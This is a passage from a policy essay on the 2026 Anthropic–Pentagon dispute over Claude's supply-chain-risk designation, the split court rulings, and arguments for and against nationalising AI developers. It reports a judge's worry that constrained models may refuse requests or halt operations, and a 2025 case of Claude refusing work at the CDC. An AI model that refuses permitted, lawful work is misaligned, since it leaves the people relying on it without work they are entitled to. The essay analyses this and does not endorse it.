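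On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to buy, while the second implied that the government needed it.

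Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Lawfare noted that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

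Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had relied on two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.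 She struck down the designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail, quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

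Lin's findings do not fully answer Katsas's point that Claude may refuse a request because of its training, even if Anthropic has no way to switch it off. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial version. But removing two clauses from a contract would not change how Claude responds. Any developer's model might refuse an order, and the Pentagon can test each model before using it. The risk of refusals therefore seems a better reason to test every supplier's models than to exclude one supplier.

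Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a stronger case for the Pentagon. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to the supplier of a critical product keeping control over its lawful military uses, because commanders can't plan around that uncertainty. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells office software to the Pentagon should have had to stop using Claude.

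The 2018 designation still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling had removed the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open on 16 November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was last updated. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

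Vickers sold navies battleships without any say in whom they could shell. Anthropic could try to impose conditions on the Pentagon because it could afford to lose the customer, but those conditions covered only its own models. Within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own supply deal, although the terms were also disputed. A single supplier can keep its product out of a use it objects to, but it can't stop that use if a competitor is willing to supply it. If all the suppliers agreed to refuse, they would be organising a boycott, which could bring another antitrust lawsuit.

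The government did not get what it wanted either. It hurt Anthropic, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it did not get Claude without restrictions. It also still wanted Anthropic's models. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Mythos.

### Should the state build AI itself?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, helped spread the idea of a race with a 2024 essay. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be asking whether it needed its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. He doubted that a start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies or should decide alone how to use it. He imagined an arrangement more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than an outright seizure.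 The Admiralty worked with Armstrong and Vickers in roughly the same way.

In March 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took office workers' jobs and refused to help the armed forces. But at the end of 2026 the leading developers were still private businesses, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

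The economist Tyler Cowen argued against nationalisation that same month. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarises his practical argument that private companies built the strongest models, governments have a poor record with advanced software, and a takeover would hand the lead to competitors. Abu Dhabi's Falcon models, which started well and fell behind, are a small piece of evidence for this. The American government's success in building the atomic bomb counts against it, although the government relied heavily on private contractors.

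In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), an extract from his column, Cowen also argues that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", rather than anything the companies might do. He gives the Vietnam War as an example of the United States acting badly. He wants the government to buy AI for national security, but he also wants the public to be suspicious of how the government uses it.

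Other opponents fear more ordinary abuses. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that a president could influence which news sources a state-run model trusts. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to end up choosing which companies and technical approaches get support.

In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders made the opposite case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They want the government to turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if the companies fail financially. They think failure is plausible because a model loses its value within months and free alternatives are only a little behind. The markets had not rejected Anthropic by November. If they ever do, the government could buy a developer cheaply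 because its models lose value so quickly, but it would then have to keep paying for new models or be left with outdated ones.

People on both sides fear unaccountable power but disagree about who is more likely to abuse it. Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives", and voters can remove a president but not the seven founders who hold so much of the power at Anthropic. However, a government that owned the developers would also be their regulator and main military customer, and nobody inside them could do what Amodei did in February. Anthropic, which had its own money and lawyers, took the government to court over actions that, in Lin's view, went too far.

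### Why a company is harder to seize than a ship

The Royal Navy could use the *Agincourt* as soon as it had a crew, and the navy had plenty of sailors. Some of the crew came from the royal yachts and some from naval prisons. The ship fought at Jutland in 1916 and stayed in service until 1921.

A government could seize a model even more quickly, since it could copy the weights onto a few disks and have the best model of that month. According to the California ruling, a developer can't update a model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. The government would therefore need the people who know how to train the next model, and much of what they know is not written down.

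The people who build the models can leave. In 2023, OpenAI's staff brought Altman back by threatening to go. Britain kept munitions workers in their jobs for two years by requiring leaving certificates, but Congress would struggle to pass a similar law, and such a law couldn't make researchers produce good ideas. Many of the researchers are also foreign citizens, and the June export order would have barred some of Anthropic's own employees from the models they had built.

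AI developers often don't own the chips they use. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies such as Amazon and Google, so a government that seized Anthropic would have to keep paying the rent or take over the cloud companies' data centres too. Some data centres are in other countries, whose governments could refuse to let Washington run them. Customers abroad could also leave. When Britain seized the *Sultan Osman*, it lost the goodwill of one customer, the Ottoman Empire. If Washington took over an AI developer, every foreign bank and ministry that used its models would have to decide whether to trust them, and could switch to Chinese open-weight models.

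In a war or similar emergency, some of these obstacles would shrink. Scientists joined the atomic bomb project willingly because they were afraid of Germany, and AI researchers might work for the government if they were as afraid of China. The companies' growing use of AI in their own research could matter more in the long run. If models do most of the work of building their successors, a government that seized the models and enough chips would need far fewer of the researchers who might quit.
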